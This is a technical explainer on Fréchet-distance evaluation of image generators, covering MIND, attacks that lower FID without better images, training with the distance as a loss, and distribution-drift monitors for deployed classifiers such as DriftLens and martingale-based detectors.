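$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_{ij}-b_{ij})^2$$

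where $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th smallest projection of the generated images onto direction $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the same for the reference images.

The fur and whiskers example shows why one direction isn't enough. The photographs have features (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and the generated images have (0, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 0). On the fur axis, both sets project to 0, 2 and 4, so every gap is zero. On the diagonal where both features rise together, the photographs project to 0, 2.83 and 5.66, while all three generated images project to 2.83. The squared gaps are 8, 0 and 8, which average 5.33. The squared gap averages about 1.94 over all possible directions, and multiplying by $3d=6$ gives a MIND of about 11.6.

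The multiplier is the product of $d$ and 3. A random direction captures on average only $1/d$ of the squared gap between two means, so multiplying by $d$ restores it. Berthet and colleagues chose the factor of 3 because it brought the values close to FID on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The two scales still don't match in general. For example, if two sets differ only in their means, MIND is three times the Fréchet distance.

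With every possible direction and unlimited images, MIND is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so matching the mean and covariance isn't enough. But it can give some differences very little weight. For example, two Gaussians might each have 2,048 features of variance 1 and differ only in that two features have a correlation of 0.6 in one Gaussian and 0 in the other. The Fréchet distance between them is 0.205, as before, but MIND is about 0.0005 because most directions hardly involve those two features.

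### How MIND compares with FID

Berthet and colleagues ran their comparisons on a diffusion model trained on the small ImageNet photographs. During training, MIND with 5,000 images closely followed FID with 50,000. It also tracked the number of training steps better than FID, which is an advantage if the images improved at every stage.

They then asked how often each measure puts sets of images in the right order:

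- **Real or generated.** The generated images should be farther from a real sample than a second real sample is. MIND separated the two reliably from about 5,000 images, and FID needed more than 10,000.
- **Checkpoints.** The measure should rank five versions of the model, saved at different points in training, from worst to best. Over 512 trials at each sample size, MIND did about as well as an MMD and a sliced version of FID.
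- **Small perturbations.** The measure should rank several levels of slight damage: blur, faint squares, or celebrity photographs mixed in at 1% to 10%. With 5,000 or more images, MIND matched the MMD, and FID did worse on all three kinds of damage.

The advantage over FID is therefore not specific to sorting and projecting, since an MMD did as well on the last two tests.

Computing MIND with 5,000 images was also more than 100 times as fast as computing FID and used less than a tenth of the memory. These figures exclude the time to generate the images, which is also shorter when only 5,000 are needed. Jayasumana and colleagues computed an MMD on 30,000 images in 71 milliseconds, compared with about 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance. But the MMD's table of similarities grows with the square of the number of images, whereas MIND only requires sorting. For MIND, between 100 and 1,000 random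 directions were enough, and 10 were too few.

Berthet and colleagues invented MIND and chose these tests for it, which they ran on one model and one collection of small photographs. They compared MIND with the plug-in estimate of FID, not the corrected estimates.

Hao Chen's paper gives an outside comparison, although Chen was also promoting a rival measure. Chen altered real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways, with increasing severity, and calculated how well each measure's value tracked the severity. The average correlation was 0.27 for FID, 0.38 for KID, 0.53 for MIND and 0.60 for an MMD that combined several bandwidths. Half of the alterations left the mean and covariance unchanged, which put FID at a disadvantage.

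Another experiment compared how often each measure detected four simpler changes. Each set had only 200 images, the features were compressed to 128 numbers, and the threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of trials.

| Change | FID | KID | MIND | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 18% | 96% | 68% | 18% |
| Random noise added | 7% | 7% | 5% | 86% | 26% | 39% |
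| Mean shifted | 67% | 97% | 93% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Two of ten classes missing | 93% | 88% | 83% | 6% | 10% | 86% |

FID, KID and MIND were good at detecting a shifted mean or missing classes and poor at detecting small changes in spread. Density had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. FID was slightly better than KID and MIND at detecting missing classes. In a related test, it was the best of twelve established measures at detecting changes in the correlations between features.

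The following table compares the measures for $n$ images per set, $d$ features and $M$ directions. The best value is 0 for the distances and 1 for precision, recall and coverage. Density can exceed 1.

| Measure | What the best value implies | Bias | Computing time grows with | Images needed | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Equal means and covariances | Too high | $nd^2+d^3$ | Tens of thousands, fewer with a correction | Mean term and covariance term, if reported |
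| KID | Equal moments up to the third degree | None | $n^2d$ | 1,000 to 2,000 per estimate | Nothing |
| CMMD | Identical distributions of CLIP features | None | $n^2d$ | Far fewer than FID | Nothing |
| Precision and recall | Each set lies within the other's balls | Varies with sample size | $n^2d$ | Same number for every generator | Realism and variety |
| Density and coverage | For coverage, a generated image in every real ball | Varies with sample size | $n^2d$ | Same number for every generator | Realism and variety |
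| MIND | Identical distributions of features | Too high | $Mn(d+\log n)$ | About 5,000 | Nothing |

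## Can the value be lowered without making the images better?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut the FID of a face generator by 66% just by choosing which of its images to count. Altering the images can also lower the value. Very different sets of features can have the same mean and covariance, and therefore the same FID. Even a picture of noise can be made to have almost the same Inception features as a photograph.

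### Different features with the same mean and covariance

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, started from the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took the features from a small network that they had trained to recognise the ten digits, not from Inception, and rearranged them in four steps:

1. Find the principal axes, which are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated.
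2. Rescale the positions along every axis to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Swap each image's positions on the first two axes.
4. Undo the rescaling.

After step 2, every axis has the same mean and variance, so the swap changes the shape of the features' distribution without changing its mean or covariance. For example, if the digits form two clusters along the first axis and one along the second, after the swap they form one along the first and two along the second. The Fréchet distance between the original and rearranged features stayed at 0.

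The team also used a class-aware version of the distance, which fits a separate Gaussian to each digit and averages the ten distances. This version rose from 0 to 539.8, compared with 99.8 for the real digits in MNIST's training set. It needs a classifier trained on labelled classes, so it isn't available for a collection of faces.

Liu and colleagues also built images to match the rearranged features. The match was rough, and the images had a Fréchet distance of 72.8 instead of 0. Many of them resembled more than one digit. For comparison, the team used a partly trained GAN's images, which were much better but were chosen for their similar Fréchet distance of 73.1. The class-aware distance was 468.6 for the constructed images and 201.4 for the GAN's.

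### Matching the moments with one picture

Berthet and colleagues tried something similar on Inception features. They proved that a small set of points can reproduce any mean and covariance. The set has two points along each principal axis, on opposite sides of the mean. Each point's distance from the mean is the square root of the total variance, and its weight is proportional to the variance along its axis.

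For example, suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 1. The total variance is 5, so the points are $(\pm\sqrt5, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt5)$. The first two get a weight of 0.4 each and the other two get 0.1 each. The variance is then $0.8\times5=4$ along the first axis and $0.2\times5=1$ along the second, as required.

With 2,048 features, this takes 4,096 points. The team made 4,096 copies of a single picture and altered each copy so that its features moved towards one of the points. The changes were invisible until the team magnified them 100 times, so a viewer would see an extreme case of mode collapse, with the same picture repeated throughout the set. FID still fell to 11.2% of its starting value.

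An MMD with a Gaussian kernel fell to 12.2% of its original value, although it can't reach zero unless the two distributions are identical. The team's own measure, MIND, fell the least, but it still dropped to 31.1% under an attack that targeted the mean and covariance. An attack designed for MIND could presumably lower it further.

These percentages are relative to the starting value. A set of identical pictures starts with a large FID, so 11.2% of that may still be a poor score. The attack also exploited the Inception network, not just the formula. The proof gives the features to aim for, but the copies could be moved toward them without looking different only because tiny changes to an image can change its Inception features a lot.

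### Fooling the feature extractor

Inception features can mislead even without a deliberate attack. Liu and colleagues damaged 10,000 CelebA faces in three ways. They added random noise, covered seven of 64 squares with a plain colour, or cut each face into 16 pieces and swapped some of them. The FIDs were 75.9, 74.3 and 70.9, respectively. The faces with swapped pieces had the lowest, and so best, score, though the team thought they looked worst and the noisy faces looked least damaged. This fits with the pooling layer's averaging over positions.

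Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) attacked the extractor in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. For each photograph, they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels in 100 steps, each chosen to bring its Inception features closer to those of the photograph. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05 against ImageNet and 9.94 against CIFAR-10.

A generator with an FID of 1.05 on ImageNet would rank among the best. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each noise image was matched to a photograph from the reference set. But a different formula using the same features wouldn't have detected the noise. If every noise image has nearly the same features as some photograph, KID, MIND and precision should all give good scores too.

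The attack also works in reverse. The team changed real ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes to push each photograph's features as far as possible from where they had been. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929. Half the budget gave 3,013. None of the ImageNet generators that Stein and colleagues tested had an FID above 17.24. (These changes target the features directly, so they don't show how far an ordinary adversarial example would move the distance.)

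### A robustly trained extractor

To make such attacks harder, Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception with a version that they had put through adversarial training. In this kind of training, one alters each training image within a set budget so that the network gets it wrong, and then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The team called the resulting distance R-FID and repeated both attacks against the new extractor. R-FID has its own scale, so its values are best compared with one another:

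| Images compared with ImageNet | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Photographs altered by at most 0.01 per pixel | 4.5 |
| Photographs with light random noise | 16.7 |
| Photographs with heavy random noise | 198.3 |
| Photographs altered by at most 0.03 per pixel | 264.6 |
| Noise images optimised to resemble photographs | 340 |

The noise images no longer scored well, and altering photographs by 0.01 now affected the score less than adding light noise did. But at 0.03, just under 8 steps on the 255 scale, the altered photographs scored worse than photographs with heavy noise. Robust training therefore forces an attacker to change the images more, but it doesn't remove the weakness.

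R-FID was also about 114 for StyleGAN2's faces, but only 0.006 between two halves of the real collection. The team took this as a sign that R-FID separates generated faces from real ones better than FID does. They didn't use human ratings to check whether it also ranks generators better.

### The distance as a training loss

Developers have competed for low FIDs since 2017. Until recently, they trained with some other objective and kept whatever lowered FID. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues showed in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* how to use the distance itself as a training loss, the number that training tries to reduce.

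One can calculate how the Fréchet distance responds to each pixel of each generated image, and adjust the generator to reduce the distance. But a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step can usually handle only about a thousand. When the team computed the distance from single batches of 1,024 images, training worsened the generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

Their solution was to keep running averages over many batches:

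$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{batch}},\qquad S_t=\beta\,S_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,S_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $m$ is the average feature vector, and $S$ is the table of average products for every pair of features. The covariance matrix is $S_t-m_tm_t^\top$. With $\beta=0.999$, a new batch makes up 0.1% of the averages, and its weight halves after about 700 further batches. Each training step then works as follows:

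1. Generate 1,024 images and compute their features.
2. Update the running averages.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the running averages and the statistics of the real photographs.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce this distance, treating the older part of the averages as fixed.

The distance thus reflects a large number of images, while the computationally intensive calculation in step 4 covers only 1,024. This training uses only the mean and covariance of the photographs' features, not the photographs themselves. The team applied the method to already trained generators, and the one whose FID had risen to 3.84 reached 0.81.

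A longer memory isn't always better. Another version stored the features of the most recent images instead of averaging. Storing 50,000 gave an FID of 0.89, but storing 500,000 gave 1.22, because many of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator.

### Scoring better than real photographs

The best result came from a generator that makes each picture in one step. Its FID on ImageNet fell from 2.29 to 0.72. Yang and colleagues also computed an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are real photographs kept apart from the training set.

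A perfect generator should score about as well as fresh photographs. A score of 0.72 means the generator matches the mean and covariance of the training photographs more closely than fresh photographs do, which is possible because it was trained to match those statistics. Chen and colleagues estimated the finite-sample bias at about 0.63 for seven other ImageNet generators, using 50,000 images. If the bias is similar here, it accounts for most of the 0.72, and almost none of the score reflects a real difference between the generated images and the training photographs in mean and covariance.

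To see what FID missed, the team used six feature extractors: Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt, MAE and SigLIP2. For each one, they divided the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of the validation images, then averaged the six ratios. Real validation images score 1 by definition, and the generator with an FID of 0.72 scored 4.86.

The three largest generators in the study all reached an FID of 0.72 when the team trained them on Inception features alone, but their average ratios were very different:

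| Generator | FID before | FID after | Average ratio before | Average ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

JiT-H's FID fell by almost two thirds, but the model got worse by the broader measure. It was also doing a harder task than before, because the team was training it to build a picture in one step instead of its usual 50.

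### Which features to train on

The same method works with any extractor. The team trained a small version of pMF on different features. The last column gives the ratio for CLIP alone, which is the fairest test because none of these models trained on CLIP features.

| Features used in training | FID | Average ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
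| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training a model on SigLIP2 features more than doubled its FID, making it much worse by that measure, and more than halved its CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues judged from sample pictures that this model and the others trained on newer features drew objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID. Their later study with voters didn't include this comparison.

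The average ratio still compares only means and covariances, and it gives most weight to the extractors with the largest ratios. SigLIP2 and CLIP, both trained on images paired with text, account for about two thirds of the starting model's average ratio of 13.70. A different set of six extractors could change the ranking.

In a stress test, the team trained the small pMF to improve its Inception-based scores, using steps 100 times as large as usual. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception score rose to 660, compared with 232 for real validation images. But its images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws. The average ratio rose to 50.66, so at least one of the other extractors detected the flaws.

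### Did the images improve?

Yang and colleagues also had 17 participants compare pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same ImageNet class, without knowing which model had made them. Over 2,929 votes, the participants preferred the trained model to the one it had started from for all three types of generator. These models had been trained using features from SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes support using the distance as a training loss but don't show that Inception features alone would have been enough.

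Precision and recall suggest that training did not make the generator's images more alike, which would be hard to judge from nine pictures. For the largest pMF, recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and precision fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Both moved closer to the values for real validation images, which are 0.66 for recall and 0.75 for precision.

Participants still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator. The generator had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the real photographs, and an average ratio of 1.89. Unlike FID, the ratio ranked the real photographs above the generator's images, as participants did.

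### Training against changing features

A generator trained for long enough on a fixed set of extractors may learn to exploit what those extractors miss. In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues called this "Fréchet hacking" and gave two examples. In the first, they left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures. The best pattern was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In the second, they trained the smallest JiT on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

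Their remedy keeps SigLIP2, Inception and MAE and adds a fourth extractor that changes during training. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and updating this extractor to increase it. The extractor's updates reveal differences that the generator hasn't yet corrected. This resembles a GAN, except that the extractor supplies features for the Fréchet formula instead of a real-or-fake score for each image.

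The extractor can increase the distance a hundredfold, without revealing anything new, just by multiplying all its features by 10. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real photographs always have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Without the rescaling, training failed and FID rose to 10.69.

They measured success with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three extractors not used in training. The table gives results for the smallest JiT. The runs in the last three rows used the same amount of computing time.

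| Extractors used in training | FID | Average ratio, three unused extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| Three fixed, trained for longer | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| Three fixed and a fourth that doesn't change | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| Three fixed and a fourth that changes | 0.79 | 6.03 |

More training and an extra fixed extractor both made the results worse, so the gain came from letting the extractor change. The fourth extractor started as a copy of Inception, the network whose gaps are best known. This suggests that whether an extractor stays fixed matters more than which extractor is used.

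For larger versions of JiT, the ratio for the unused extractors fell by 34% to 41%. For the largest pMF it fell only from 2.69 to 2.50, perhaps because there was less to correct. Gao and colleagues show sample pictures with cleaner textures and fewer flaws, but their main evidence is again a set of Fréchet distances. The three unused extractors are a fair check only if developers don't train on them too.

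## How does the distance become an alarm for a deployed model?

A monitor for a deployed model uses the same Fréchet formula as FID, with three changes. A window, which is a batch of consecutive live inputs, replaces the 50,000 generated images. The features often come from the deployed model itself instead of Inception. The engineer uses the distance to decide whether to raise an alarm rather than to rank generators.

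The finite-sample bias matters less for such a decision. If clean windows of a given size always score about 1.1, the engineer can use 1.1 as the baseline and look for higher values. Random variation between windows matters more because it determines how small a change the alarm can detect.

### From live inputs to a decision

Greco and Cerquitelli (2021), in *DRIFT LENS*, proposed a monitor of this kind and tested it on one text classifier. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, extended it to images and audio. Their system, DriftLens, works as follows:

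1. Pass the training data through the deployed classifier and keep the features from one of its last layers.
2. Find the principal axes of these features and keep only the positions along the first 150.
3. Store the mean and covariance of these 150 numbers as the reference statistics.
4. Draw 10,000 random windows from clean data that the classifier didn't train on, and compute each window's Fréchet distance to the reference statistics. These distances form the null distribution, the values to expect when nothing has changed.
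5. Discard the highest 1% of them and use the highest remaining value as the alarm threshold.
6. In use, divide the live inputs into windows of the same size and raise an alarm whenever a window's distance exceeds the threshold.

The first five steps happen once, before deployment. DriftLens also repeats the calculation separately for each class, grouping inputs by the classifier's predictions, which requires no correct labels.

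The classifier already computes its own features, so using them for the distance requires no extra feature extraction. For images, the alternative is a general-purpose extractor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used the Fréchet distance on CLIP features, among other measures, to sort image collections by how far they lie from a classifier's training data. The order was largely the same across three versions of CLIP. However, the study compared whole collections, not short windows of live data.

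Step 2 is necessary because windows are small. The text classifiers in the DriftLens tests have 768 features, so their covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and it is singular for any window of fewer than 769 inputs. Keeping only 150 axes reduces the number of distinct entries to 11,325, but the system then can't detect a change confined to the discarded axes. The 150 axes it keeps are those along which the training data vary most, and a future fault may lie along others.

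The clean windows in step 4 must come from held-out data because a network's features can differ slightly between its training data and fresh data. Resampling fresh data builds this harmless difference into the threshold. A common alternative is to shuffle the reference and live inputs together, split them at random many times, and use the distances between the two parts as the null distribution. Viehmann (2021), in *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances for bridging the gap*, prefers to draw the null distribution from reference data alone. If the live window contains faulty inputs, shuffling spreads them over both parts, so the distances no longer describe clean data. Shuffling also requires repeating the whole calculation for every window.

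### Choosing the window and the reference

Baier and Dragiev's paper in Schäfer and Quint's *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021* (2021) describes the choice of window size. Their example is an online payment provider whose model predicts which customers will fail to pay. The provider learns only weeks later whether a prediction was right, so the monitor compares a window of the most recent requests with the training data, using a separate Wasserstein distance for each input feature. It could detect, for example, a software change that sends prices in cents instead of euros. A small window gives a noisy estimate, while a large one delays the alarm because older, correct requests outnumber the faulty ones at first.

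They suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it when an alarm proves false. This reduces false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real faults the final threshold will miss. Comparing features separately also misses changes in the correlation between them, as in the example of fur and whiskers.

The reference can change over time. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) describes a monitor that compares consecutive time periods. This suits sudden changes, but a slow one may never trigger an alarm. If the mean moves by 0.1 from each period to the next, consecutive periods have a Fréchet distance of only 0.01. After 50 such steps, the distance from a fixed reference is 25.

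### How many bad inputs does it take?

A window often mixes good and bad inputs, and the good ones make a fault harder to detect. Suppose a monitor uses 64 uncorrelated Gaussian features with variance 1, windows of 1,000 inputs and exact reference statistics. A fault shifts the feature vector of every bad input by 5 units in the same direction. If every input is bad, the mean moves by 5 and the spread stays the same, so the Fréchet distance is $5^2=25$.

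If only a share $p$ of the inputs is bad, the mean moves by $5p$, which gives a mean term of $25p^2$. The bad inputs also stretch the cloud of points in the direction of the displacement, where the variance rises from 1 to $1+25p(1-p)$. The distance is therefore

$$25p^2+\left(\sqrt{1+25p(1-p)}-1\right)^2$$

If 5% of the inputs are bad, the distance is $0.0625+0.2295\approx0.29$. If 1% are bad, it is $0.0025+0.0137\approx0.016$, less than a thousandth of the distance when every input is bad.

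The monitor has to detect these amounts on top of the value for clean windows. The bias formula gives an average clean value of $64/1000+64\times65/4000\approx1.10$. With $d$ features and a window size of $n$, the variance is about $2d/n^2$ for the mean term and $d(d+1)/(4n^2)$ for the covariance term. These come to 0.000128 and 0.00104, which gives a standard deviation of 0.034.

| Bad inputs in the window | Added distance | Typical estimate | Standard deviations above clean windows |
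|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 1.40 | More than 8 |
| All | 25 | 26.1 | More than 700 |

An alarm threshold that 1% of clean windows exceed would be about 1.18. Windows with 5% bad inputs will nearly always exceed it, but windows with 1% bad inputs will do so only about 3% of the time. The fault must affect slightly more than 2% of inputs to trigger the alarm in half of the windows.

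Larger windows make small shares easier to detect. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0034, and a 1% share puts the distance almost five standard deviations above the clean average. But the engineer then waits ten times as long for each decision.

Most of the scatter comes from features unrelated to the fault. If the engineer knew the direction of the displacement and monitored only that, 1,000 inputs would give a standard deviation of 0.0016, and the 1% share would stand out clearly. But nobody knows the direction before a fault occurs.

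### Tests of DriftLens

Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of a classifier and a dataset, covering text, images and speech. Most tests simulated a shift by adding inputs from a class that the classifier was not trained on. Others blurred the images or introduced people from groups missing from the training data. In one, the classifier was trained to predict occupations from biographies in which every nurse was a woman, and the shifted inputs included male nurses.

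The team tested clean windows and windows with a shift of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, which in most cases was the share of inputs that were shifted. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of clean windows without an alarm and the share of shifted windows with one. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0. One that is right about 99% of clean windows and 70% of shifted windows scores 0.82.

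| Method | Average score, larger datasets | Average score, smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DriftLens | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MMD | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Cramér–von Mises test | 0.55 | 0.40 |

DriftLens was the best method in 15 of the 17 cases. This is stronger evidence for the whole system than for the Fréchet formula. DriftLens took its threshold from held-out clean data, whereas the other methods compared each window with training data and used a standard significance level of 5%. If a classifier's features differ slightly between training data and fresh data, a sensitive test will reject clean windows too. Greco and colleagues saw many false alarms from the last two methods in the table, especially with larger windows. MMD might have done much better with a threshold from the same held-out data.

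On a laptop, DriftLens checked a window in at most 0.2 seconds, excluding feature extraction, even with a reference set of 500,000 inputs. The size of the reference set hardly affects this time because the monitor stores only means and covariances. The distance also followed the severity of the shift over time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85 whether the shift came suddenly, grew gradually or came and went.

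Computing a separate distance for each class can show which classes a shift affects. When a landscape classifier received pictures of the sea, which it had not been trained on, the distances for "glacier" and "mountain" rose most, while the distance for "forest" hardly changed. Feature-based clustering of the pictures classified as "glacier" then produced a group of sea pictures, so an engineer could see what had caused the shift.

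The tests did not include shifts below 5%, where dilution is most severe. Greco and colleagues also drew every window at random and kept the classes nearly balanced, though the classes in live inputs may not be.

### Monitoring confidence instead of features

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, monitor a classifier's confidence, which they measure by how strongly its probabilities concentrate on a few classes. They use clean data to calculate a set of confidence levels and the minimum share of inputs that should exceed each one. If at least 40% of inputs should exceed a level but only 25% of a window's inputs do, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The detector averages the shortfalls over all levels and tests statistically whether the average is too large to be chance.

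The team tested windows of 10 to 1,000 images on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, unfamiliar objects and adversarial changes. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a shifted window gets a higher alarm score than a clean one (guessing would give 50), averaged over all shifts for one classifier.

| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
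|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shortfalls | 78 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on class probabilities | 61 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| MMD on features | 75 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Test of average confidence | 64 | 74 | 84 | 90 |

Confidence shortfalls worked best with small windows. The comparison didn't include a Fréchet distance, and the MMD could use only 1,000 reference images, compared with 49,000 for the other methods.

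The averages hide large differences between shifts. For photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, the MMD on features scored 96 with just 10 images, while confidence shortfalls scored 61. For slightly zoomed-out pictures in windows of 50, confidence shortfalls scored 81 and the MMD 68. An engineer could run both kinds of monitor, because a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar object even when its features are unusual. Confidence shortfalls also measure only drops in confidence, so a camera that keeps sending the same easy picture would not trigger that monitor.

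### False alarms over many windows

Viehmann points out that a threshold that 1% of clean windows exceed would not work for a monitor that runs several hundred tests a day. At 300 windows a day, it produces three false alarms a day on average. For one false alarm a month, only about 1 in 9,000 clean windows may exceed the threshold.

A null distribution of 10,000 windows contains only about one value that extreme, so the threshold would depend on one or two unusual windows. Viehmann instead fits a smooth curve to the resampled values and reads small probabilities from it. This works only if the curve has the right shape at its far end. In the dilution example, a bell curve would raise the stricter threshold from 1.18 to about 1.23, which windows with 5% bad inputs would still exceed.

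Another approach keeps a running score and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a network to tell new inputs from the original ones. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, so it is right half the time. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the score is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\big((1+e)/2\big)^n}$$

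Each right guess multiplies the score by about 1.46, and each wrong one by about 0.54. These average 1, so guessing doesn't raise the score on average. Such a score is called a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under Doob's inequality, a martingale score that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. Hindy and colleagues therefore raise an alarm at 100, which takes at least 13 right guesses.

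The test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft steers along a runway using a camera. The method raised an alarm after about 15 steps when noise was added to the camera images, and after about 22 when the aircraft moved to a new airport. An older martingale method needed about 38 and 63 steps for the same changes. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 repetitions.

The team ran one monitor on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. Noise should change only the images, while a new airport should change both, so the combination of alarms suggests whether to replace the camera or retrain the model.

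These shifts affected every new input. With this formula, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If only 5% of the new inputs are bad, even a perfect network can't be right more than 52.5% of the time, because it can only guess about the other inputs, which look exactly like the old ones. A score with smaller steps would eventually grow, but it might need thousands of inputs.

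The same kind of running score can use Fréchet distances. For each window, let $p$ now be the share of the null distribution with a distance at least as large as the window's. Each window then multiplies the score by $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which averages 1 for clean windows. A window at $p=0.01$ multiplies the score by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125, above the alarm threshold of 100. The 1% limit holds only if the windows don't overlap and clean windows behave like independent draws from the null distribution.

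### Short windows are narrower than the reference set

Live inputs rarely behave like independent random draws. A good reference set for an outdoor camera covers day and night, every season and all kinds of weather, while a window of consecutive images may cover ten minutes of one night. The two distributions therefore differ even when the camera and the classifier work perfectly. Viehmann reports that monitors in practical use often reject the hypothesis of equal distributions with p-values as extreme as $10^{-10}$, even though a person looking at the inputs sees no relevant change.

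Resampling clean windows at random from the whole reference set doesn't solve this, because each window then mixes day and night. Setting the threshold from windows recorded in normal operation would include the natural variation, but Viehmann warns that the higher threshold may miss real faults.

His alternative, the partial Wasserstein distance, compares the window with only part of the reference set. It matches the live inputs to a chosen share of the reference inputs, selected to make the total distance as small as possible. Suppose a single feature measures brightness, the reference images have the values 1 to 10, and a window contains two images. The table gives the ordinary squared 2-Wasserstein distance and the partial one, which uses the best-fitting 20% of the reference set.

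| Window | Brightness | Full distance | Partial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, day and night | 3, 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, night only | 1, 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Fault that adds 3 to each value | 6, 11 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Frozen night picture | 1, 1 | 28.5 | 0.5 |
| Severe overexposure | 13, 14 | 70 | 16 |

The full distance is larger for the healthy night than for the fault that adds 3, so no threshold can flag the fault without also flagging the healthy night. The Fréchet distance, which is about 21.6 for the healthy night, has the same problem.

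The partial distance is zero for both healthy windows. It is still positive for the frozen picture, because each reference image can match only a limited number of live images, so the second copy must be matched to a different reference image. For the milder faults, the partial distance is small enough that random variation could easily hide it.

Viehmann tested both kinds of distance on photographs in ten classes, with windows of 50 images and a reference set of 1,000. Half of the windows were balanced and half contained a single class. The full distances produced many false alarms on clean single-class windows. The partial Wasserstein distance produced far fewer but often missed weak blurring. A partial version of the MMD, which reweights the reference images to fit the window, did well at both avoiding these false alarms and detecting weak blurring.

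A monitor that stores only one mean and covariance matrix can't use partial matching, because these don't show which reference images were taken at night. The engineer could store separate statistics for day and night and compare each window with the matching set, which Viehmann considers significant extra work. DriftLens does something similar for changes in the mix of classes by computing a separate distance for each class, provided that each class has enough inputs in the window.

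## Does a larger distance mean that the model makes more errors?

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but an engineer usually wants to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. The engineer can't count those mistakes without labels for the live inputs. If accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, the engineer could use the distance to estimate accuracy without labels.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to predict accuracy without labels: from the model's confidence in its answers, the distance between the new inputs and the training data, or the agreement between several models.

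### Learning the relation from altered test sets

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, fitted a regression that predicts a classifier's accuracy from the Fréchet distance. Each data point in this regression is a whole test set. Their method has five steps:

1. Take labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Replace the background of every image with a patch from one randomly chosen photograph.
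3. Pick three of six alterations at random (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and sideways or vertical movement) and apply them to the images at varying strengths.
4. Record the classifier's accuracy on the altered set, and the set's Fréchet distance from the training data in the features of the classifier's second-to-last layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and fit a straight line to accuracy against distance.

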